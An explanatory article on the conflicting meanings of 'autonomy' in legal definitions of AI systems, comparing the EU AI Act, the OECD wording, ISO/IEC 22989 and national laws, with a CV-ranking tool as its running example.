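# Conflicting meanings of autonomy in legal definitions of AI systems

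## What a legal definition of an AI system decides

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on the people who build and use software that most of these laws call an "AI system". Each law has to define that term before its duties can apply. The most common definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It describes a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Many versions also mention the system's autonomy. Lawmakers and standards bodies use that word, or equivalent phrases, to mean several different things, and the meaning they choose can determine whether a law covers a piece of software.

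### The definition as a coverage test

An employer might receive 400 applications for one job and use a tool to rank them. If a recruiter reads only the top twenty, the other 380 applicants may never learn why they weren't called.

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) will require risk assessment, record-keeping, documentation and human oversight for tools of this kind. But the Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of an AI system, as the European Commission explains in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). If a tool fails this coverage test, none of the Act's duties or bans apply to it, however risky its use.

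Suppose the employer has only a database, which drops every applicant without a degree and sorts the rest by years of experience. The European Commission treats databases that sort or filter by set criteria as basic data processing, which falls outside the definition of an AI system, because people wrote all the rules and the software only carries them out. The employer could add a rule against career breaks, which would fall hardest on mothers, and the AI Act would still not apply. Equality law and data-protection law would apply, since neither depends on this definition. Now suppose a developer trains a model on ten years of the firm's hiring records, and the model learns from them which features of an application went with success. That tool is an AI system because of its method, even though the applicants and the use are the same.

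Human involvement does not exclude a trained tool from the definition. In the European Commission's interpretation, a system that needs a human to supply every input still has some independence if it produces the output by itself. In its guidelines' recruitment example, a system's suggestion of a candidate is a recommendation if people then evaluate the candidate, and a decision if the employer's process applies the suggestion automatically. Both count as outputs of an AI system.

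### Catching too much or too little

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2023) calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation, given the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. Schuett argues that over-inclusion violates the principle of proportionality, which in the EU limits lawmakers to what their objectives require, and that under-inclusion violates the principle of effectiveness.

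Definitions based on achieving goals are both too broad and too narrow. They cover a program that plays board games, which hardly needs regulation. Read strictly, they also exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because it does not achieve its goals, even though that failure makes it more dangerous.

New York City faced the problem of over-inclusion. In 2017 the city council created a task force to examine the city's automated decision systems, whose members could not agree on what counted as one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), a city agency objected at one hearing that the proposed definition might cover simple calculations such as spreadsheet formulas. After eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal from addressing how the city used such systems to defining which ones should be subject to oversight.

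The EU guidelines may instead exclude too much. The European Commission excludes from the definition systems whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could match, even if they technically rely on machine learning. Its examples, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, are harmless. But a tool that scored job applicants by the average performance of past recruits from the same university would be just as simple. On a literal reading it might fall outside the Act, even though it could damage a career as much as a neural network could.

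Schuett proposes that laws define their scope by naming risky techniques, applications and capabilities instead of using the term "AI". The AI Act partly follows this advice. It sets its scope with a broad definition of AI, then classifies the systems it covers, mostly by application.

### Which texts bind anyone

Four texts supply most of the wording in this dispute, and they differ in legal force.

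As an EU regulation, the AI Act is binding and applies directly in every member state, without first being written into national law. Authorities can fine those who break it. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change its definition of an AI system.

The European Commission states that its guidelines on the definition are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission gives no exhaustive list of the systems the definition covers, and asks for each system to be judged on its architecture and functions. This is in tension with the principle of legal certainty, which, as Schuett notes, requires that people can tell exactly what their obligations are. A second set of guidelines, covering which systems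 count as high-risk, is still a draft, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard treats it as a strong sign of how the Commission will assess systems and expects national authorities to follow it.

The OECD's text is a recommendation between governments, first adopted in 2019. Countries that adhere to it make a political commitment, but it does not bind companies. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022 by the two main international standards organisations, is a voluntary standard that defines terms. It binds a firm only where a contract or a law refers to it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a United States federal agency, published the fourth text, the AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023. It is also voluntary.

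Texts without legal force influence legal definitions of AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and 896 academic papers, and traced most regulatory and standards definitions back to the OECD's work. The European Commission also borrows the OECD's division of a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and argues that its own reading of "inference" does not contradict ISO/IEC 22989.

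A standard acquires legal effect if the EU publishes it in its Official Journal as a "harmonised" standard for the AI Act. The law then presumes that a system conforming to the standard meets the matching requirements. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard so far for AI systems, on quality management. Conforming to ISO/IEC 22989 does not create this presumption.

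### Tiers, roles and dates

Once a system has passed the coverage test, the AI Act sorts it by risk. The dates below include the changes of July 2026.

| Tier | What falls in it | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Listed practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work | Ban | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
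| High-risk: listed uses | Specified uses in eight areas, among them employment, education and law enforcement | Risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: products | AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, mainly safety components | Broadly the same duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content | Disclosure or marking | 2 August 2026 |
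| The rest | Spam filters, AI in video games | No duties specific to the tier | – |

The ranking tool is one of the listed uses. The European Commission names CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI. *Employment Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the draft guidelines include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates. The duties for such tools were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

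Under the European Parliament and Council's amended text, a system already on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a ranking tool from 2026 unchanged well into the 2030s without the high-risk duties applying to it.

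The duties of people and organisations depend on their role. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The software company that sells the ranking tool is its provider, and the employer is its deployer. An employer that builds a tool for its own recruiters is both provider and deployer.

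Most AI systems fall outside these tiers, but Article 4 of the Act still obliges providers and deployers of any AI system to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use such systems sensibly. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty in 2026, so that nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge, but they kept it for all providers and deployers. The European Commission therefore goes slightly too far in its definition guidelines when it says that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act.

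The tiers also make an overly broad definition much less harmful than an overly narrow one. A provider whose spam filter is wrongly included faces a little paperwork and some legal doubt, but if the definition wrongly excludes a tool that decides who gets an interview, no later provision of the Act can bring it into scope.

### Four ideas close to one word

In the AI Act, autonomy means that a system can work to some degree without human involvement. ISO/IEC 22989 uses the word only for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. A United States defence statute for fiscal year 2019, which Schuett quotes, describes AI in part as a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight. The AI Act treats learning during use as a separate, optional feature, which it calls adaptiveness.

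These ideas can give different results for the same product. Suppose the developer trains the ranking tool once, freezes it and sells it. The tool orders applicants by itself, so it has autonomy in the AI Act's sense. It cannot change its own goal, so it has none in the ISO sense. It does not learn from the applications it processes. A lawyer could argue either way about whether CVs the developer never saw count as unpredictable circumstances.

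### Whether the law applies, and how much oversight it asks for

Autonomy can determine whether a law covers a system, and how closely people should watch a system that the law covers. The European Commission's guidelines use it in both ways in consecutive paragraphs. They call the level of autonomy "a necessary condition" for being an AI system, then describe it as an important consideration when a provider designs human oversight and other safeguards.

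"Level" is a confusing word for the coverage test, because any system designed to operate with some reasonable degree of independence passes, and independence beyond that makes no difference. Oversight, however, comes in degrees. One employer's recruiters might read every application and use the ranking only as a second opinion. Another employer might let the same kind of tool reject the bottom half of applicants overnight. Both use an AI system, but the second needs much stronger safeguards, such as a way to catch and reverse wrong rejections before the post is filled.

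The high-risk label does not depend on the amount of human involvement either. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. A provider may still claim an exemption for a listed use if, for instance, the system performs only a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work or improves something a person has already finished. The part that people play can help to prove this, but adding a human sign-off is not enough. The exemption is not available for any system that profiles people, which in EU law means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. A tool that scores applicants on their work history will normally do that. Splitting the tool into a module that reads CVs and a module that scores them would not help the provider,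 because the Commission would assess the combination as a single system.

A provider who argues that its tool is not autonomous because a recruiter approves every shortlist has therefore confused the two uses of the word. The recruiter's approval affects how the provider designs oversight, but it does not take the tool outside the Act.

Lawmakers can make the same mistake when they borrow a definition. The ISO meaning would be a poor coverage test for hiring software, since a tool can rank applicants without changing its own goals, and nearly all such tools would be excluded. It makes more sense as a trigger for extra supervision, because a system that could rewrite its own goals would need closer watching than one that cannot. The AI Act's meaning works as a coverage test because almost every system meets it, but for the same reason, meeting it indicates very little about how much supervision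 a system needs.

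## The OECD wording and the laws that copied, changed or dropped it

The AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" comes from the OECD, whose member governments agreed on a definition of an AI system in 2019 and revised it in 2023. In both OECD versions, the sentence about autonomy describes AI systems in general, and software does not have to satisfy it to count as an AI system. Many lawmakers who borrowed the definition moved "autonomy" into its main sentence, where lawyers can read it as a condition, while others left the word out.

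### The 2019 and 2023 versions

The OECD's current definition of an AI system is in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which its Council amended on 8 November 2023. The OECD's explanatory article *What is AI?* marks the changes from the earlier text.

| Part | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
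| What the system does | "can [...] make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

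The words "human-defined" fitted badly with systems whose objectives nobody wrote down. A driving program may contain a rule to stop at red lights without stating the rule's purpose, such as avoiding accidents. A language model learns to imitate its training text, and its engineers may not know which objectives it has picked up. A provider could have argued under the 2019 wording, but not under the 2023 wording, that such a model is not an AI system because it pursues no human-defined objectives.

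The OECD still traces every AI system's objectives back to a person who started its development, though it accepts that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and that some set objectives for other systems.

The new verb, "infers", changed which systems the definition covers more than anything else in the revision. A spreadsheet formula that projects next month's sales from this month's could meet the 2019 wording, because it makes a prediction for an objective that a person set. The 2023 wording also requires the software to work out how to produce its output, which the formula does not do because a person has already done it. The OECD extends "infers" to the building phase, when a developer derives a model from data, so a tool that learned its ranking method from old hiring records meets the 2023 wording even if it never learns again.

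Inference is still not a sharp test, because the OECD does not limit it to machine learning. One of its examples is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, and it found good moves by reasoning about how the game might continue. The OECD concedes that AI and other software lie on a continuum of features, with no clear line between them.

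The autonomy sentence changed less. The 2019 version could mean either that some systems have more autonomy than others or that a single system's level changes, as when a car drives itself on the motorway and hands control back in town. The OECD settled on the first meaning by adding "different". It also dropped "designed to operate", which tied the level of autonomy to the developer's intentions. The new sentence better fits cases where an employer gives a ranking tool more or less independence than its developer planned.

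The OECD does not appear to have intended the 2023 revision to change the role of autonomy in the definition. Its five listed aims include clarifying what objectives are and covering systems that generate content, but none concerns autonomy. The closest aim concerns systems that continue to evolve after deployment, which explains the addition of "adaptiveness".

### What the OECD means by autonomy

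The OECD definition does not explain "autonomy". An explanatory memorandum published four months later defines it as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement, once people have delegated autonomy to it and automated the process (OECD, 2024).

This explanation is partly circular, since it uses "delegation of autonomy" to say what autonomy is. But it does show that autonomy in the OECD's sense is something people hand over. An employer who lets a tool reject applicants overnight has given it more autonomy without changing its software. The tool does not have to form its own aims, which the ISO meaning would require.

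The words "learn or act" are harder to apply because they combine two abilities, and a system can have one without the other. Suppose one ranking tool updates itself every week from new applications but leaves every decision to recruiters, while another never learns after its release but rejects applicants without review. The OECD offers no way to decide whether the tool that learns without people or the one that acts without them has more autonomy. Learning also overlaps with adaptiveness, which the definition lists separately from autonomy in the same sentence.

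"Without human involvement" is also hard to apply because people take part in every system at some stage. The OECD notes that human supervision can occur during design, data collection, testing, deployment or monitoring. The developers of a ranking tool, for example, choose its training data and check its results before they sell it, and then it ranks applicants by itself. People are heavily involved over the tool's whole life but hardly at all when it ranks applicants. A law that borrows the OECD's meaning therefore needs to specify the stage at which human involvement is measured.

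The Recommendation itself does not use a system's level of autonomy to set the amount of oversight. Under it, those who develop and use AI should provide safeguards suited to the context, such as a capacity for human oversight. Since May 2024 it has also called for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. Neither provision mentions the system's autonomy. The Recommendation does list the "autonomy of individuals" among its values, but this means people's freedom to run their own lives.

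### Why a sentence about variation excludes nothing

The first sentence of the OECD definition determines what an AI system is. The second, "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy", compares systems that already qualify, just as "dogs vary in size" compares animals that are already dogs. A provider who proves that its tool has very little autonomy has therefore shown only that the tool is near the bottom of the range.

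A lawyer might object that every phrase in a legal text should have some effect, and that a system with a level of autonomy must have at least a little autonomy. This argument has some force when the phrase is in the main sentence of a binding definition, as it is in the EU's. It is weaker for the OECD's, where the phrase is in a separate sentence. Even if the argument succeeded, the minimum autonomy required would be so low that almost any software that computes a result would have it.

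The history of the phrase also suggests that the word "levels" helped to bring systems within the definition. According to Sun and colleagues, the OECD's expert group held in 2019 that an AI system consists of sensors, operational logic and actuators, the parts that act on the world. Read strictly, this would have excluded software that calculates credit scores, which has no actuator because bank staff approve or refuse the loan. The group's diagram allowed people to serve as sensors and actuators, so the software and the staff together formed the system. In later years, Sun and colleagues write, such cases were usually classified as AI with a "low level of autonomy".

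Older descriptions could have worked as a test of whether a system is autonomous. Sun and colleagues quote one from 2016, in which an autonomous system can perform certain tasks "in an unstructured environment without human supervision". The OECD replaced this yes-or-no property with a scale that has no minimum. A legislator who wanted autonomy to exclude any system would have to add a minimum, for example by covering only systems whose outputs take effect without a person's approval, which would remove most hiring tools from the law.

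The OECD describes its definition as inclusive, covering systems from simple to complex, and did not intend it to settle what a law should cover. It expects that users may need additional criteria to narrow the definition for a particular context, and it leaves questions of liability to individual jurisdictions. Sun and colleagues point out that such open wording suits a non-binding text but has regulatory consequences once a binding law borrows it.

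### How the wording spread

In a 2026 review, Sun and colleagues trace the OECD wording to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The OECD's expert group adapted the textbook's account of an agent that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and the 2019 Recommendation drew on the group's work.

The OECD shaped its 2023 revision partly to align with the EU's draft AI Act, and the EU then moved its final text closer to the OECD's. The two definitions still differ on autonomy, because the AI Act has the newer language on inference and implicit objectives but keeps the OECD's 2019 phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Sun and colleagues mistakenly list that phrase among the additions the EU took from the OECD's updated text.

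Their evidence is stronger for some places than for others because their manual search of regulatory and policy texts concentrated on the EU, the United States and China. That search stopped in October 2025, and only 37 of the academic papers they screened went into the analysis. For countries such as South Korea and Vietnam, the best evidence of borrowing is the wording of the laws.

### The Council of Europe convention

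The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, copied the OECD's wording most closely. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says it adopted the OECD's 2023 definition because of the quality of the OECD's work and the need for countries to use the same terms.

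The Council of Europe's draft of December 2023 already put autonomy in a separate second sentence, and the final treaty kept it there. The legal commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the adopted first sentence, which differs from the OECD's in one small respect: outputs "may influence" environments, where the OECD has "can influence".

According to the explanatory report, the definition distinguishes AI systems from simpler software that automatically executes rules written solely by people. Autonomy plays no part in that distinction, because ordinary software can also have it. A payroll program that runs every night unattended has a good deal of autonomy in the OECD's sense of acting without human involvement.

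Under the treaty's explanatory report, states that join may specify the definition further in their own law, "without limiting its scope". The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but if courts and governments follow it, a state could not narrow the definition by requiring a high degree of autonomy.

The treaty had 21 signatures by September 2026. The EU ratified it that May and became its first party, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states.

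### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. An unofficial English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is titled *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). It defines an AI system as an AI-based system that, for a given objective and "with various levels of autonomy and adaptability", infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions. The definition's references to a "given" objective and a "real and virtual environment" resemble the OECD's 2019 text, while its mention of adaptability resembles the 2023 revision.

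The term "AI-based" relies on the act's separate definition of artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and understanding language. Software has to meet this definition first, so coverage depends largely on how closely the software resembles human thought.

The autonomy phrase is in the main sentence, so a provider could try to treat it as a condition. It might argue that a ranking tool that never learns after release has no adaptability and so falls outside the act. But "various levels" sets no minimum, and the act's list of "high-impact" uses also weakens the argument. That list includes evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights, such as those made in hiring and lending. Developers often freeze such tools before selling them, so much of the list would have little to apply to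 if the definition excluded frozen tools.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from a technology-policy think tank in Washington, criticizes the South Korean definition as too broad and recommends narrowing it to systems that create new problems for governance. The definition includes "autonomy", but ITIF evidently did not think the word was enough to exclude ordinary software.

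South Korea amended its AI Basic Act on 20 January 2026, two days before the act took effect, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's edition (KLRI, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, describes the act's definition of an AI system as including "varying degrees of autonomy and adaptability". The act may change again, since the science ministry has opened an early review of it, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*.

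Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law defines artificial intelligence almost as South Korea's does, as human abilities carried out electronically. Its definition of an AI system follows the OECD's 2023 text on objectives, inference and outputs. In the translation from the government's news service, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), such a system performs AI functions "with various levels of autonomy", a phrase that again sets no minimum level.

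The next words of the Vietnamese definition could exclude many systems, depending on the translation. VGP's version continues with "have self-adaptation ability after deployment", and Vietnam Law Magazine's *Terms in the 2025 Law on Artificial Intelligence* has "capable of self-adaptation". Both seem to require the ability to adapt, which a frozen ranking tool would lack. LuatVietnam (2025), a legal publisher, translates the same phrase as "may exhibit adaptiveness", which is also the AI Act's wording and makes adaptation optional.

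The Vietnamese original, *có khả năng*, can express either an ability or a possibility, so the wording alone does not settle whether a system must be able to adapt. Reading adaptation as optional makes better sense of the rest of the law, which requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated audio, images and video. Many chatbots and image generators do not change their models in use, so excluding them would defeat much of the purpose of those duties.

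Vietnam bases its risk classes on other criteria: the sector, the range of users, the scale of the impact, and the effect on rights, safety and security. The law's general principles call for human oversight of all decisions and actions of AI systems, whatever their level of autonomy.

### Brazil, California and Canada

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. The bill defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, "with different degrees of autonomy" (in translation), how to generate results. The phrase appears in a similar place in South Korea's definition, and Brazil's wording excludes no more systems than South Korea's does.

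California's Assembly Bill 2885 (2024) added a common definition of artificial intelligence to several of the state's codes. It covers an engineered or machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The OECD had used "vary" to describe differences between AI systems, but California applied it to each system, which brought back an ambiguity that the OECD had removed a year earlier. Taken literally, the law would cover a car that hands control back to the driver in town but exclude a ranking tool that always works in the same way. It is very unlikely that legislators wanted this, and a court would probably read the clause as a shortened version of the OECD's statement.

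Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, covered technological systems that process data "autonomously or partly autonomously". Unlike the OECD's wording, this required at least partial autonomy, so software with none would have fallen outside the definition.

The scope of the Canadian bill would have depended heavily on the word "partly". If a recruiter uploads 400 CVs and presses a button, the tool still ranks them by itself, which would probably have been enough to make it partly autonomous. The bill also named techniques, such as neural networks and machine learning, but the list ended with "another technique", so it narrowed the definition very little. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and no court ever interpreted the wording.

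### Definitions without the word

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (2024) and Texas's House Bill 149 (2025) leave autonomy out of their definitions. Both keep the substance of the OECD's first sentence, which covers a machine-based system, explicit or implicit objectives and inference from inputs, but drop the second, which mentions autonomy. The ranking tool meets both definitions because it infers from applications how to order the applicants. Including the second sentence would probably not have changed which products are covered. The requirements for covered systems are a separate matter, and in Colorado's 2024 act they depended heavily on the tool's role in decisions about people.

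The United States Congress drew on the older OECD material for the definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, codified at 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). The definition keeps the 2019 phrase "human-defined objectives", so someone can still argue under it that a language model has no such objectives. It omits the sentence on autonomy and adds that the system perceives environments, abstracts those perceptions into models, and uses the models to formulate options.

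These steps closely follow the text of the OECD's expert group, which Sun and colleagues reproduce, with one important change. The expert group accepted models built "manually or automatically", while Congress required the abstraction to happen "in an automated manner". An expert system whose rules were all written by hand could therefore meet the expert group's definition but not the federal one. So although the federal definition never mentions autonomy, it sets a stricter condition on human involvement than most definitions that do. That condition concerns how the model is built, not how the system behaves in use.

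In the table, a "description" is wording that no system can fail, and a "condition" is wording that some software would fail.

| Jurisdiction and text | Wording on autonomy | Condition or description | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe, Framework Convention | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | Description, in a separate sentence | EU ratified in May 2026; five ratifications needed |
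| South Korea, AI Basic Act | "with various levels of autonomy and adaptability" | Description in effect, though in the main sentence | In force since 22 January 2026; under review |
| Vietnam, Law No. 134/2025/QH15 | "with various levels of autonomy" | Description in effect; the words on self-adaptation may be a condition | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | "with different degrees of autonomy" (translated) | Description in effect | Senate approved it in December 2024 |
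| California, Assembly Bill 2885 | "varies in its level of autonomy" | Condition if taken literally; probably a description | In force since January 2025 |
| Canada, Bill C-27 | "autonomously or partly autonomously" | Condition, with a low minimum | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 24-205 | None | – | Signed in May 2024; amended and postponed since |
| Texas, House Bill 149 | None | – | Took effect in January 2026 |
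| United States, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | None; models must arise "in an automated manner" | Condition on how the model comes about | Enacted in January 2021 |

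## Operating without human involvement in the EU AI Act

The EU put the OECD's 2019 phrase on autonomy into the main sentence of the AI Act's binding definition of an AI system, so a system must have some autonomy before any duty under the Act can apply. Very little software fails this condition. Almost all the doubtful cases depend on whether the system infers, and the European Commission explains inference using "autonomously" in a second sense that is hard to reconcile with operating without human involvement.

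### The wording of Article 3(1) and recital 12

Article 3(1) defines an AI system in one sentence, which the European Commission divides into seven elements in its guidelines of July 2025.

| Element | Wording in the Act | What it excludes, on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "a machine-based system" | Nothing that runs on a computer, even a quantum computer |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
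| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because "may" makes it optional |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | The Commission names no system that would fail |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Ordinary software, and some simple or long-established methods |
| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Little, since ordinary software can also predict and recommend |
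| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Little, since an effect on a flow of data is enough |

The article does not explain autonomy, but Recital 12 in the Act's preamble explains it as AI systems having "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and "capabilities to operate without human intervention". A recital helps courts interpret a regulation, but it cannot override the articles.

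The words "designed to", which the OECD dropped from its own definition in 2023, mean that a system's autonomy depends on how its developer designed it. If an employer tells its recruiters to redo every ranking by hand, the ranking tool still has the autonomy its developer built into it, and the employer is still using an AI system.

### How autonomy entered the definition

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined AI systems by technique, as software built with any method on an annexed list that ranged from machine learning to statistics and optimisation. The definition did not mention autonomy. The word appeared only in a recital, in the statement that AI systems "can be designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

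The member states' governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, which is separate from the Council of Europe. Many of them found the proposal too broad and ambiguous because it might cover simple, classical software, according to the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The Czech government, which was about to chair the negotiations, offered four options in that paper:

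- return to the Commission's proposal
- keep the compromise text of the time, which added the ideas of learning, reasoning and modelling
- limit the definition to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches
- limit it to machine learning alone

None of these options used autonomy to narrow the definition, but the paper suggested a test of human involvement for the later high-risk classification. Under that test, a fully automated decision in a listed use would always have counted as high-risk.

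Autonomy entered the definition soon afterwards. Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk* quotes the new draft as requiring a "certain level of autonomy". The phrase seems to set a minimum, but the recital in the Council of the EU's July *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) did not explain what autonomy was or how much a system needed.

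In September, the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022) explained autonomy as the degree to which a system functions "without external influence". In October, the Czech presidency replaced "a certain level" of autonomy with "elements" of autonomy for clarity and precision, according to the Council's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022). The Council's negotiating position, *General approach* (2022), kept "elements of autonomy" and changed "external influence" to "human involvement".

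Both changes made the condition easier to meet. A provider could have argued that its tool had some autonomy but less than "a certain level", whereas "elements" only have to be present. The change to "human involvement" matters when one machine controls another. For example, if a scheduling program starts the ranking tool every night and sets how many applicants to keep, the tool works under external influence but without human involvement. It therefore has more autonomy under the November wording than under the September wording.

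The October draft's recital also stated that people give AI systems their final objectives, while the systems may set intermediate objectives without human intervention. But the Council never made goal-setting part of what it meant by autonomy.

In its June 2023 position, the European Parliament adopted the OECD's phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and removed the techniques from the definition. The Parliament's recital referred to a system's independence from human control, while the final recital refers to independence from human involvement. The Council of the EU (2023) circulated draft agreements on the definitions before a negotiating session on 6 December. The final Act kept the Parliament's phrase on autonomy, added the OECD's new language on adaptiveness and inference, and put the techniques in recital 12.

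| Date | Text | Autonomy in the definition | Explanation in the recital |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None | None; mentions "varying levels" |
| July 2022 | Council, second compromise | "certain level of autonomy" | None; mentions "varying levels" |
| September 2022 | Council, third compromise | "a certain level" | Functioning "without external influence" |
| November 2022 | Council, general approach | "elements of autonomy" | Functioning "without human involvement" |
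| June 2023 | Parliament's position | "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human control |
| June 2024 | Final Act | "varying levels of autonomy" | "some degree of independence" from human involvement |

### What the Council wanted to exclude

The Council of the EU wanted criteria clear enough to separate AI from "more classical software systems". In the cover note to its general approach, it said it had limited the definition to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches for this purpose. It did not mention autonomy as a way to make the distinction. A recital in the general approach excluded systems that automatically carry out rules written only by people, and this exclusion remains in recital 12 of the Act.

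Autonomy could not have excluded classical software by itself, because an unattended payroll program is also highly autonomous in the Council's sense. The governments seem to have added the word as part of a definition that sounded narrower, without identifying any particular software for it to exclude.

BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of European employers, praised the Council's decisions on the definition but warned that the law as a whole would limit the use of AI in Europe.

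### Who fails the autonomy condition

The European Commission (2025) issued the first version of its guidelines in February 2025, when the definition and the Act's first bans began to apply. Paragraphs 14 to 21 of the July version cover autonomy.

The European Commission places systems on a scale of human involvement, from those in which people perform every function by hand to those that work with no human involvement. Only systems designed to work "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention" fail the autonomy condition. All others meet it, including systems that people supervise or to which they have delegated part of a process.

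Even a system that depends on a person for all its input meets the Act's autonomy requirement if no human has manually controlled or "explicitly and exactly specified" its output. The ranking tool easily meets this requirement because it puts the recruiter's 400 CVs in an order that nobody chose in advance.

Software fails the AI Act's autonomy condition only if it leaves the whole result to its user. Suppose a recruiter orders 400 name cards on a screen by dragging each one into place. The program stores and displays the order, but the recruiter decides every position, so the program has no autonomy in the Act's sense. Few vendors would call such a program AI anyway, which suggests that the condition excludes little.

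A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience is harder to classify. On the more consistent reading, it meets the autonomy condition because the recruiter specified a rule, not an output, so any exclusion from the definition of an AI system has to rest on the inference condition. One could argue that the recruiter did specify the output, since the rule fixes the order exactly. But the same would be true of an expert system, a program that applies rules and facts encoded by specialists, and the Commission states that such a system has enough independence if it can produce a recommendation by itself.

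Recital 12 refers to "some degree" of independence, but the Commission's guidelines sum up the condition as "some reasonable degree". "Reasonable" could mean that a trivial amount is not enough. However, the Commission's only examples of systems with too little independence are fully manual ones, so a provider would be unwise to rely on that word.

The Commission also writes that a system's capacity for inference is "key to bring about its autonomy". If that is right, any system that infers how to produce its outputs has some autonomy, so the autonomy condition never excludes a system that meets the inference condition. But the inference condition does exclude some systems that have autonomy, such as the payroll program.

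### Inference does the sorting

The European Commission calls inference the "indispensable condition" that distinguishes AI systems from other systems. The Commission judges inference mainly by how developers build a system, and two families of technique qualify. In machine learning, a system learns from data, as when a spam filter learns from emails people have labelled. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, a system reasons from knowledge experts have encoded, as early programs for medical diagnosis did.

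Paragraphs 40 to 51 then describe four groups of systems that fall outside the definition.

| Group | Examples | Commission's reason | Human involvement in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aids to mathematical optimisation | Models that speed up weather simulations or allocate satellite bandwidth | They do not go beyond "basic data processing" | None needed for each output |
| Basic data processing | Database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards | They follow fixed rules without learning, reasoning or modelling | A person may enter a query, but the software computes the result |
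| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches ahead | It applies predefined rules and does not learn from data | The program chooses its own moves |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting a share price from its historical average | A basic statistical rule performs as well | The software computes the forecast |

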